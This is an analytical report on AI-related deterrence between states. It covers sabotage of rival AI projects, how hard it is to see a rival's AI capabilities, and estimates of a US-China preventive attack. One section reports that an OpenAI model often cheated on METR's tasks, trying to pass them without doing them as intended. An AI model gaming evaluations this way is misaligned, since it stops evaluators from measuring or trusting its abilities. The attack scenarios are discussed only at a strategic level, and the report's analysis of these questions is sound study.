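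Rehman and his colleagues argue that even a rival that believes the threat might continue, because giving up its AI program would be about as bad for it as losing the program to an attack. If an attack had a hypothetical 70% chance of destroying the program, continuing would leave the rival a 30% chance of keeping it, while obeying would leave none. The threat would therefore give the rival a reason to stop only if an attack would also do some further harm.

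Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state should direct the threat at the most dangerous methods, such as recursion, and leave the rival free to develop other AI. The rival would then give up much less by obeying. A rival that continued would also have to spend money and effort protecting its project, even if nobody attacked it. If it refused to negotiate after milder sabotage, other states would learn that it was determined to win.

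Using force to stop a rival's project would work better if developers could easily separate dangerous AI from the rest. MIRI points out that AI abilities tend to improve together, so a model built to be an excellent programmer will probably also be better at AI research. A country could also approach recursion in small steps, none of which looked serious enough to justify an attack. Abecassis adds that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years, and suggest that inspections could support earlier red lines if those projections are wrong.

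They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. However, that threat only requires other countries to refrain from an attack, while MAIM would require a country to stop doing something valuable at home, which is usually harder to achieve by threats.

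### How much delay an attack would buy

MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that other losses would outweigh success. MAIM relies mainly on denial, so it matters whether sabotage can stop an AI project or only slow it down.

MIRI expects that an attack on a rival's AI project would, in most cases, delay it rather than stop it. Developers monitor a model closely while they train it, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier copy. Even the Stuxnet worm missed most of the centrifuges at Natanz, and AI hardware is harder to attack as a whole because different organizations run different kinds of equipment in many places. Someone could also switch off the machines before a worm reached them all. It would be similarly hard to hit enough of the hardware with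 missiles.

The MIRI analysis describes tabletop exercises in which players take the roles of governments and AI companies. The American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but did not stop their progress. Its writer had never seen an exercise in which spying, hacking or even bombing stopped AI development, but acknowledged that the sample was small. The outcomes also depended on what the organizers assumed sabotage could do.

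In one quantitative model, even extensive attacks on computing hardware caused a delay of roughly one to five years. A government could recover much of the lost time by taking over the surviving hardware and giving it to a single project. The model covered only attacks on hardware, so also killing researchers or destroying chip factories might cause a longer delay.

Delaying a rival's AI project by a year could be very valuable to a country that is only months behind. Suppose China is nine months behind the United States. Sabotage that delays the American project by six months would leave China three months behind, while a one-year delay would put it three months ahead. If the United States then delayed the Chinese project by a year, the original gap would return. An attacker therefore has to estimate both how long the delay would last and whether the victim could delay the attacker's own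 projects in return.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence, because slowing the race gives governments more time to negotiate. MIRI considers it dangerous to rely on delay, because a determined rival will accept the losses if sabotage cannot make its project fail. The state trying to stop it will then have to threaten broader attacks, which are more likely to lead to war. MIRI would instead set limits much earlier, on the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. Rivals could more easily check compliance with such limits, but countries that complied would lose some benefits of advanced AI.

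Dispersing or burying data centers would make any attack less effective. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would take a lot of time and effort, which a country in a race can hardly spare. The Emirates are nevertheless considering both after Iran's attacks. Distance between sites can slow the training of a very large model, so dispersal is a bigger drawback for training clusters than for servers that run banking apps.

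### Sabotage that nobody claims

Wildeford and Delaney question whether a state could reliably identify who had attacked its AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, does not require a state to know whom to retaliate against. A rival damages the project because it considers the project dangerous, and the damage delays the project whether or not the attacker is identified.

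Hendrycks and Khoja want the early, limited attacks in the escalation ladder to show how worried the attacker is and how far it might go, as well as to have a physical effect. The target can receive this message only if it knows that it was attacked and by whom. A company whose training run fails might blame a bug in its own code and start again, much as Iran may have blamed faulty machines before anyone discovered Stuxnet.

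A mistaken accusation could be worse. If an American data center burned down because of bad wiring during a crisis with China, officials might mistake the fire for Chinese sabotage and escalate. A state that admitted its sabotage would avoid this confusion but would lose the main advantage of acting covertly, which is that the victim may not feel obliged to retaliate.

### When better security leaves missiles as the main option

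A laboratory that makes covert sabotage harder could make a violent attack more attractive, because security that keeps out hackers and corrupt insiders does little against a missile. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that nations with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its best models.

In an invented example, a state would lose 100 points if its rival won the race. The state loses 5 points by using covert sabotage, which stops the rival 60% of the time. A missile strike stops the rival 80% of the time, but the state loses 50 points because of the war that follows. Better security cuts the success rate of sabotage from 60% to 10% and has no effect on missiles. The table shows the state's expected loss for each choice.

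| Choice | Rival certain to win if left alone, weak security | Rival certain to win if left alone, strong security | Rival has a 40% chance, weak security | Rival has a 40% chance, strong security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| covert sabotage | 45 | 95 | 21 | 41 |
| missile strike | 70 | 70 | 58 | 58 |

In this example, covert sabotage is the best choice if the rival's security is weak, whether leaders are certain that the rival will win or give it only a 40% chance. If security is strong, a missile strike is the best choice when leaders are certain that the rival will win, but at 40%, doing nothing is slightly better than sabotage. In that case, leaders would choose a strike only if they put the rival's chance above about 64%.

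The argument therefore applies mainly to a laboratory whose rivals think it is close to success. Suddenly increasing security at that stage could also look like a sign that the laboratory had found something important. Improving security early is safer because a rival then has less reason to panic. If covert sabotage fails, a rival state may still have options other than missiles, such as cutting off the supply of chips or negotiating inspections.

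Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors. Following both recommendations would be awkward for a laboratory, which would have to keep out terrorists and criminals yet remain vulnerable to a great power's intelligence service. It is hard to see how a company could aim for that, or how it would explain the decision to its own government.

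### Think-tank papers as evidence of intention

A paper like Stokes's is weak evidence of what a government intends. CNAS takes no institutional positions, and its papers express only their authors' views (CNAS, 2025). Think tanks also publish proposals for almost every possible crisis, whether or not a government is preparing for it. RAND researchers criticized MAIM in 2025, and RAND then published *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which offers a different strategy for the transition to AGI. Collecting only the papers about bombing would give an analyst a distorted picture of American thinking.

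Ideas from outside government sometimes become policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how certain beliefs became popular in Washington after the release of ChatGPT, including that AGI was imminent and that whoever got it first would gain lasting dominance. Some people who held such beliefs took jobs in the White House. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, though recommending a program to build AGI first is a much smaller step than deciding to bomb a rival's data center.

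An analyst in Beijing could nevertheless find Stokes's paper alarming. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an article in the Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, stresses Stokes's time in the White House and notes that Kurt Campbell, a founder of CNAS, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy there. It warns that extreme ideas could pass "through the revolving door into official policy." That is possible, since American officials often move between think tanks and government. But the article is also meant to embarrass Washington, so it is poor evidence of what Chinese intelligence officers privately believe.

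Americans likewise have difficulty telling whether Chinese publications reflect government policy. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University discussed AGI in a Chinese military newspaper article, which is available in English as *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*. Hu was the chief designer of the Chinese military's first large-scale computer wargaming system, so the article suggests that an influential military scholar takes AGI seriously, but it does not show that China plans to attack American laboratories. A text published by Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center at a leading Beijing university, recommends AI safety as a topic for high-level talks with the United States, though it is not an official statement of Chinese policy either.

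Publishing such proposals may also affect the intentions they describe. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a LessWrong post about *Superintelligence Strategy*, complained that Hendrycks and his coauthors presented what they wanted to happen as inevitable and seemed to be attempting a self-fulfilling prophecy. If Chinese officials read that sabotage is inevitable, they may prepare to carry it out, and American officials may treat those preparations as proof that the prediction was right. The same commenter praised the paper for openly discussing the possibility of bombing data centers, a subject other writers had mostly avoided. Such openness could help governments see the danger before a crisis, so publication might reduce the risk as well as increase it.

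Evidence from inside a government would be more informative than another dozen think-tank reports like these. Stokes urged the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures against a Chinese project. A leak showing that they had begun to choose targets, or a budget that funded weapons designed to destroy data centers, should raise the estimated chance of an attack. But routine contingency planning could produce much of the same evidence, and the most revealing documents would be secret.

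### What the two governments have announced

Neither the United States nor China seems to have publicly threatened to attack the other's AI projects because of their progress. CNAS reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. After another summit in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). In a statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). The next exchange was due by November.

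The Chinese name might mean that Beijing is less concerned with superintelligence than Washington is. This would fit Stokes's judgment that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Chinese policymakers but is not the central goal it is in Silicon Valley. Beijing may also prefer a broader term for diplomatic reasons. The difference in wording is not enough evidence to decide between these explanations.

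The dialogue is only weak evidence that neither side would attack, because talking is easy and a government considering sabotage would have good reason to keep doing it. Planned talks did not prevent the attack on Iran in June 2025. Regular meetings would be more reassuring if the two countries also made concessions they could not easily reverse, such as letting foreign inspectors into their largest data centers.

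The incident channel could be useful even if neither side trusts the other. If an American data center failed during a crisis, officials could use the channel to ask China about the failure before deciding how to respond, and to share evidence that the cause was an accident. They would learn little from a simple denial, though.

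## What outsiders can know about a rival's AI capabilities

A government that wants to stop a rival's AI project before it becomes too dangerous has to judge how close the project is to a capability threshold. This is the level at which the danger to others, or their reason to act, rises sharply. In 2026, even the companies that built the most advanced models could not always tell whether a model had crossed such a threshold, and neither could the outside testers they gave access to. Foreign intelligence services usually have less information than either group.

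### Two models that were hard to grade

OpenAI grades its models by how much harm they could do in fields such as cybersecurity, and its highest grade is Critical. Under its April 2025 rules, a model qualifies if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach this level (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, August 2026). On September 1, it declared Astra its first Critical model (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, September 2026).

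OpenAI had the model and its own test results, yet it took 25 days to commit publicly to a grade. It may have decided earlier and delayed the announcement. The grade also depends on how cautious the company chooses to be. A foreign government that treated "Critical" as a red line that triggers a response would be reacting to OpenAI's caution as well as Astra's abilities.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, tries to express a model's ability as a single number, the 50% time horizon. This is how long a person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

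In June, METR (2026) calculated three very different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated by trying to pass tasks without doing them as intended.

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

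METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest figure would put Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and that the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

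Each way of scoring is defensible. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure seems fair, because the model has not shown that it can do the job. But it might have done the job honestly if cheating had been harder, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. A government worried about hacking might care most about the highest figure, because getting around a test is a little like getting around a security system.

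How METR scores cheating can change a model's measured time horizon by more than the gap between the leading countries. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report by The Information, says that horizons in METR's newer data double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, going from 11.3 hours to 270 takes about four and a half doublings, or 16 months. The United States is probably only months ahead of China, so an analyst in Beijing could place the same American model just ahead of China's best or far ahead of it, depending on the scoring.

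METR updated its measurements on November 20, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The update's title says that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal's article, Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

The models did worse when the work called for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also fell short of people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is a problem for anyone watching for AI that can do its own research, because testers can measure progress best where a computer can check the answer, and a computer can't check whether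 a research direction is promising.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He relies on data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the tasks that AI completes are far shorter than METR's trend suggests. From June to October, the length of real work tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than well-known forecasts predicted. He uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not released comparable detail. Two foreign intelligence services could therefore both consider the public evidence and reach opposite conclusions about the danger, one from METR's chart and the other from Naam's.

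### How much faster Anthropic was moving

A rival would probably most want to detect AI systems that speed up AI research. In September, Anthropic reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

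It is hard to calculate how much Claude speeds up the work from the share of it that Claude does. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, the whole would take 74% as long as before, which is only 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be much higher because Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or lower if people have to spend time checking what Claude did.

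Anthropic gave METR access from August 12 to October 29 to information on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR concluded that by October, Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but said this estimate was also very uncertain.

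Anthropic's other estimates differed. In informal Slack polls, employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR considered very weak evidence. Anthropic estimated a speedup of 1.7 times in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. Six weeks before METR's report, the company had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

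METR got a higher figure than the Haiku documentation because METR counted models that Anthropic had not yet released. As thezvi explains, someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have argued that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. So a rival that had tested every model Anthropic released could have missed the acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that the details might speed up other AI developers. Foreign governments can read METR's conclusion but cannot check it, and a suspicious reader might assume the removed material describes something worse. Others might suspect exaggeration, since Anthropic was preparing to go public and might have gained from seeming far ahead.

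METR warned that the index behind its estimate may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the evaluation.

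### Signs that are visible from outside

An AI project leaves physical traces. The table compares what outsiders can learn from the main ones with what remains hidden.

| Sign | What it shows | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| buildings and cooling equipment | location, size, progress of construction | which models run inside |
| electricity supply | roughly how many chips can run | how many are training new models |
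| chip purchases | how much computing power was added | its purpose, and how efficient the software is |
| published models | abilities at the time of release | stronger models that are not yet public |

Large data centers are easy to find in satellite images. The research group Epoch AI uses these images and building permits to estimate the power capacity of the biggest ones, partly by counting and measuring their cooling equipment. This works because computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which the operator has to remove. A large site is therefore hard to keep secret. Iran, for example, published a map of Stargate UAE.

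It is much harder to learn what a data center is used for. Suppose, using invented numbers, that satellite images show a site with 500 megawatts of power, and that each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. The site then has room for about 330,000 chips. The operator might use 30% or 70% of them to train new models, and the building would look the same from above. The operator might also have found a training method that gets three times as much out of each chip. Training at the site could therefore be equivalent to using anywhere from 100,000 to 700,000 chips with the old method, even if the outsider counted the chips correctly.

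The operator can also change the mix of work within hours, as Yandex does each evening. Heat and power readings might show that the machines stayed busy overnight, but probably not what they were doing.

Developers can spread a training run over several sites. Google's 2023 technical report on its Gemini models says the company trained the largest one across multiple data centers. An outsider who watched only the biggest campus could underestimate a project, though satellites might find the other sites. Underground halls like those the Emirates are considering would hide the machines better, but they would still need power lines and a way to release heat.

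A country may find it easier to hide what a data center is used for than to hide the data center itself. Syria had to disguise its reactor because it had no innocent use for one. A secret AI project can run in an ordinary commercial data center, whose operator already needs chips and electricity to serve millions of customers. In a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian uses of AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart.

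Outsiders may also be looking for facilities that are too large. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) warn in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* that rivals might be unable to detect advances made in a small data center. The paper lists as an open question whether AI will make important scientific discoveries in such places. If AI does, some traditional warning signs would lose their value, though new ones might appear.

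### Arnold's and Rehman's objections to MAIM

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) could deter a bid for dominance only if rival states could notice the bid in time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they could. He accepts that states should watch data centers, chips and computing power, but thinks new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter just as much.

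His best evidence is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025. DeepSeek spent considerably less and used much less infrastructure than American companies did for their leading models, and its developers partly credited better algorithms. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 surprised them, and it could easily have surprised an analyst who had counted China's chips correctly.

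Arnold is also concerned about speed and dispersal. A laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before a rival clearly understood it. At least a dozen American laboratories are building advanced models, some at several sites, so an intelligence service could watch most of them closely and still miss the one that made the breakthrough.

China and the United States would probably not be equally able to assess each other's AI capabilities. Arnold thinks China would find this easier, because American laboratories have poor security and an open society gives spies more room to work. Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate. But leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models for anyone to download and examine, which helps American analysts once a model is released.

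Spying could make matters worse, since agents who steal documents to judge a rival's progress may also take the methods behind it. The rival cannot tell whether they came to assess its progress or copy its methods. The rival also has good reason to spread false information that makes its AI look less advanced, because a project that seems harmless is less likely to be sabotaged.

Arnold describes two kinds of error. In one example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence, and sabotages the project. In the other, American spies miss a powerful new model design and China gets superintelligence first. Fear of the second error could push leaders to attack on weak evidence. Each side might also expect the other to attack out of the same fear, and so attack first.

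He recommends tracking more signs and agreeing on clear thresholds for action. His account of the problem is more convincing than his solution, because a new algorithm leaves no trace that a satellite can photograph, and adding it to a list of things to watch would not change that.

Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute, asks whether anyone would recognize the moment superintelligence arrived. Within weeks of the first Soviet atomic test, American and British aircraft had collected radioactive dust from it on paper filters, but some senior American officials did not believe the test had happened until they saw further intelligence. Rehman thinks that superintelligence is unlikely to leave any such physical trace, and that people would accept its existence only gradually, especially if it did not match their idea of intelligence.

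His point applies even inside a laboratory. In August, OpenAI could examine Astra freely and was still unwilling to give a definite answer. A test score is weaker evidence than a radioactive sample, which can prove that a bomb exists, because the score has to stand in for many abilities that nobody has measured.

Stokes's paper for CNAS acknowledges that the phases before and after each country gets AGI could blur together if AGI turns out to be "neither discrete nor observable". The paper recommends tracking both the inputs to AGI and the performance of advanced models. This would help outsiders follow gradual progress, but it could not show them when AGI arrived if there was no definite moment of arrival.

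### Espionage, gradual progress and vague red lines

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race for superintelligence rather than Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The distinction matters little to the owner of a data center, because a mistaken attack does the same damage either way.

They also think states can learn a lot by spying. Stolen documents could have revealed Anthropic's unreleased models, which satellites could not. But METR spent 11 weeks with access to the company's data and staff, and its estimate still ranged from 1.3 to 3. A spy who obtained everything METR saw would have been just as uncertain. Even with perfect espionage, a rival would know only what the developer knows, which may not be enough to determine whether the project is dangerous.

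Progress may also be slow enough for a rival to notice, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect. The evidence from Anthropic fits this so far, because its pace seems to have roughly doubled over about a year. But METR's estimate came out only after most of that year had passed, so a rival can learn of even gradual changes well after they happen.

The speed of progress also affects the motive for an attack. Pruet and colleagues compare two extremes. If AI improves gradually as developers spend more on it, a country that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting. If a small lead could suddenly become decisive, attacking looks better. Their intermediate case is AI with extraordinary abilities in a few narrow fields, such as cybersecurity. Astra may be such a case, so its Critical grade in cybersecurity is weak evidence of whether it could transform military technology.

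Hendrycks and Khoja think a red line can deter without being precise. They suggest that governments start with vague red lines and clarify them in regular talks. They compare vague red lines to the law, where deliberately vague words such as "reasonable" still influence behavior.

A vague red line may well persuade a cautious rival to stay well short of it, but it is less useful to the state that has to enforce it. If hackers shut down the American power grid, the government would know within minutes that something had happened, even if it had never said exactly how much damage would bring retaliation. But it might not notice for months that AI had taken over most of the research in a foreign laboratory.

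Inspections could help outsiders learn about a rival's AI capabilities. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections of data centers and ways of checking where chips are. They call the early research promising, but Arnold objects that the tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps prefers more openness to a slower race. In her paper in the 2025 collection, she argues that the most dangerous period is the long one before AGI, when states know that rivals are making progress but cannot tell how much. Fast development might then be safer than slow, provided that governments could follow it through published tests, computing power and electricity use. She admits that a country that opened up while its rival stayed secret could put itself at a disadvantage. Anthropic's behavior illustrates the difficulty. The company gave METR access but then withheld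 the evidence because it could have helped competitors.

### How often an alarm would be wrong

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival's project has a 5% chance of being near a dangerous threshold. An intelligence service watches its chip purchases, electricity use and messages, and raises an alarm if they look suspicious. The alarm sounds in 80% of cases where the project is near the threshold and 20% of cases where it is not.

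Out of 1,000 such cases, the project is near the threshold in 50, and the alarm sounds in 40 of them. It also sounds in 190 of the other 950. When the alarm sounds, then, there is only a 17% chance (40 in 230) that the project is near the threshold. To raise that to an even chance, the service would have to cut its false alarm rate from 20% to about 4%.

The absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm. The alarm does not go off in 770 cases, and the project is near the threshold in 10 of them, or 1.3%. This is reassuring unless the rival knows what the service is watching and has learned to avoid triggering the alarm.

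Leaders who get a warning from one intelligence service will probably ask a second. How useful the second service's answer is depends on its sources.

| | The two services have independent evidence | Both rely on the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| both alarms sound, project near the threshold | 32 of 50 cases | 40 of 50 cases |
| both alarms sound, project not near | 38 of 950 cases | 190 of 950 cases |
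| chance that the project is near if both sound | 46% | 17% |

Suppose that leaders will order an attack if they think the chance that a project is near the threshold is above 40%. They receive two alarms and treat them as independent evidence, although both services studied the same satellite images. Over the 1,000 cases, they would attack 230 times, and more than four in five of those attacks would hit a project that was not near the threshold, which Bas and Coe would call a mistaken war. The leaders would also do nothing in 10 of the 50 cases in which the project was near.

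### Estimating what the attacker believes

In this example, the chance of an attack would still be 20% even if someone inside the laboratory knew for certain that the project was not near the threshold, because the attacker acts on its alarms whether or not they are correct. An analyst forecasting an attack therefore has to estimate what the attacker believes about the project. Knowing the project's real state helps only to the extent that the attacker can see it too.

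Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection as Kreps, expects outsiders to have trouble following progress toward AGI, but thinks the actual rate of progress matters less to stability than what decision-makers believe about it. He describes the danger of an attack to stop a rival's "real or imagined progress". Leaders might strike a laboratory because they wrongly believed it was about to make their nuclear weapons useless.

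Beliefs about AGI can also make a government less likely to attack. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting China to copy it quickly and make better use of it. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. A government with these beliefs would have little reason to attack, even if it knew that an American laboratory was close to AGI, and more reason to steal the technology.

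An analyst can estimate what a government believes about a rival's AI capabilities by starting with what that government can see and what it usually looks at. If governments behave like those Yarhi-Milo studied, their intelligence services will concentrate on chips and data centers, which are easy to count, though the counts leave out algorithms. A president might be more impressed by a conversation with the head of an AI company than by such figures.

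Rumors could badly mislead a rival government. A spy who obtained Anthropic's Slack polls, but not METR's reasons for distrusting them, could truthfully report that employees of a leading American laboratory thought they were working up to 12 times as fast with AI. Because the report would come from inside the company and contain a precise number, a foreign government might give it more weight than METR's careful range of 1.3 to 3.

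CSIS's *Red Kraken* urges American intelligence agencies to draw up extensive lists of signs that adversaries are adopting AI, and to have AI experts on staff or within easy reach. Such lists would help the agencies follow a rival's progress, but forecasting an attack by that rival requires different signs, ones that show what its leaders think about foreign laboratories. These might include urgent meetings between the leaders and their AI scientists, official speeches that begin to describe a foreign project as a threat to the country's survival, or a sudden increase in attempts to recruit the project's staff. Most of these signs have innocent explanations, and the meetings would probably be secret.

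If people recognize superintelligence as slowly as Rehman expects, a laboratory could also cross the threshold months before any foreign government noticed, so crossing it would not provoke an immediate attack. The risk of attack might rise only later, when a leaked document or an impressive demonstration convinced a foreign government that it was falling behind. The risk could also rise too early, after a false alarm about a project that was still years from success.

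## Estimates of a preventive attack between the United States and China

Two analyses published in 2025 estimate how likely the United States and China are to attack each other over AI. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, writing for RAND, judged that the chance of war is low. Oscar Delaney, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gave probabilities that imply that if the United States tries to build superintelligence, there is a 42% chance of Chinese attacks that set American AI back by at least six months. Much of the difference arises because the analyses estimate the likelihood of different events.

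### What raises the pressure to attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines whether a state might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for itself or deny them to a rival. The paper assumes that rapid progress continues and considers how that would affect relations between states, without trying to settle whether AGI is technically feasible.

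Their framework has four variables. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes them from a later version of the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). The table applies each variable to AGI.

| Variable | Pressure to attack is higher if | Pressure is lower if |
|---|---|---|
| expected shift in the balance of power | leaders expect AGI to bring a large, sudden and lasting advantage | AGI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces |
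| effectiveness of an attack | the rival's project depends on a few vulnerable sites | the rival has dispersed, hardened and duplicated its data centers |
| cost of an attack | leaders think they can avoid a general war | leaders expect an attack to start one |
| belief that conflict is inevitable | leaders expect a stronger rival to attack them or make extreme demands | leaders think they could live with a stronger rival |

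Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, that these changes will come quickly, and that the first country to build AGI will keep its lead. If AI instead spreads as slowly as most technologies have, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to risk a war.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the variables combine. A state would lose 100 points if its rival got AGI and used it against that state. The state's leaders think there is a 60% chance that the rival would do so, and a 50% chance that an attack would prevent it. The attack is therefore worth 100 × 60% × 50%, or 30 points. If the state would lose 40 points by attacking, its leaders should not order the attack. If they become certain that the rival would use AGI against them, the attack is worth 50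 points and they should order it. But if the rival has dispersed its data centers, so that an attack has only a 20% chance of success, the attack is worth 20 points even to leaders who are certain, and they should not order it.

This is why the RAND paper recommends dispersed and redundant data centers. The paper acknowledges that this recommendation depends on AGI requiring very large amounts of computing power. Dispersing data centers would do less to protect a project that depended mainly on a few researchers, whom an attacker could kill or kidnap.

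### Who would attack whom

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is "low in absolute terms". One reader might take "low" to mean 1% and another 10%. They also concluded that a preventive war is more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

The framework suggests that a country that already had AGI would know the technology was real, and might be strong enough to attack at little risk to itself. A country trying to prevent a monopoly, by contrast, would have to attack a stronger rival, probably before anyone was sure that AGI was close.

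By this reasoning, Chinese laboratories would be in more danger than American ones if the United States got AGI first. But if China's leaders expected American strikes on their laboratories after that, they would have an extra reason to sabotage the American project beforehand, so the two kinds of attack are not independent.

The later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, changes the comparison in its abstract from preventive "war" to preventive "attacks". A state can attack without starting a war if the victim decides not to retaliate or cannot tell who was responsible. The abstract still describes only the risk of war as "low", and that description does not cover covert sabotage.

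Leaders' beliefs about AGI matter so much in this framework that warning them could be dangerous. Clark notes that policymakers ought to know how powerful AI may become, but those who believe it are more likely to consider an attack. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) find a similar problem in the case for an American race to superintelligence, which assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. If China makes the same assumptions, it has good reason to use force against an American project. A president who used them to justify a crash program would therefore give Beijing grounds to fear it.

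### Delaney's three probabilities

Delaney breaks the case for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) into three claims and estimates how likely each is, given the ones before it. For simplicity, he assumes the United States is ahead and China is the attacker, though he notes that Russia may have more reason to attack because it cannot otherwise compete.

| Claim | Delaney's probability | Chance that all claims so far are true |
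|---|---|---|
| China expects to be almost powerless if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% | 70% |
| China then attacks, and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
| the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | 25% |

He defines "almost powerless" as the Communist Party having lost control of China or China no longer being a great power. The mildest attacks he considers are hacking and covert sabotage, such as hiring American criminals to cut cables or blow up a data center. The more severe ones include frequent assassinations of researchers, missile strikes and, at the extreme, nuclear explosions high above the United States that would destroy electronics across much of the country. He thinks China is far less likely to use the most violent methods.

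Delaney chose 70% for China's fear because he expects Chinese leaders to understand AI much better in the coming years, though they may never take talk of world domination seriously. He thinks China would have a strong motive to attack but might find it psychologically and institutionally hard to begin. He expects the United States to back down more often than not because Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world.

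Current Chinese opinion seems to put the chance that China fears disempowerment below 70%. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual and think that putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If the chance that China fears disempowerment were 30%, the chance of effective attacks would fall from 42% to 18%, and the final estimate from 25% to 11%.

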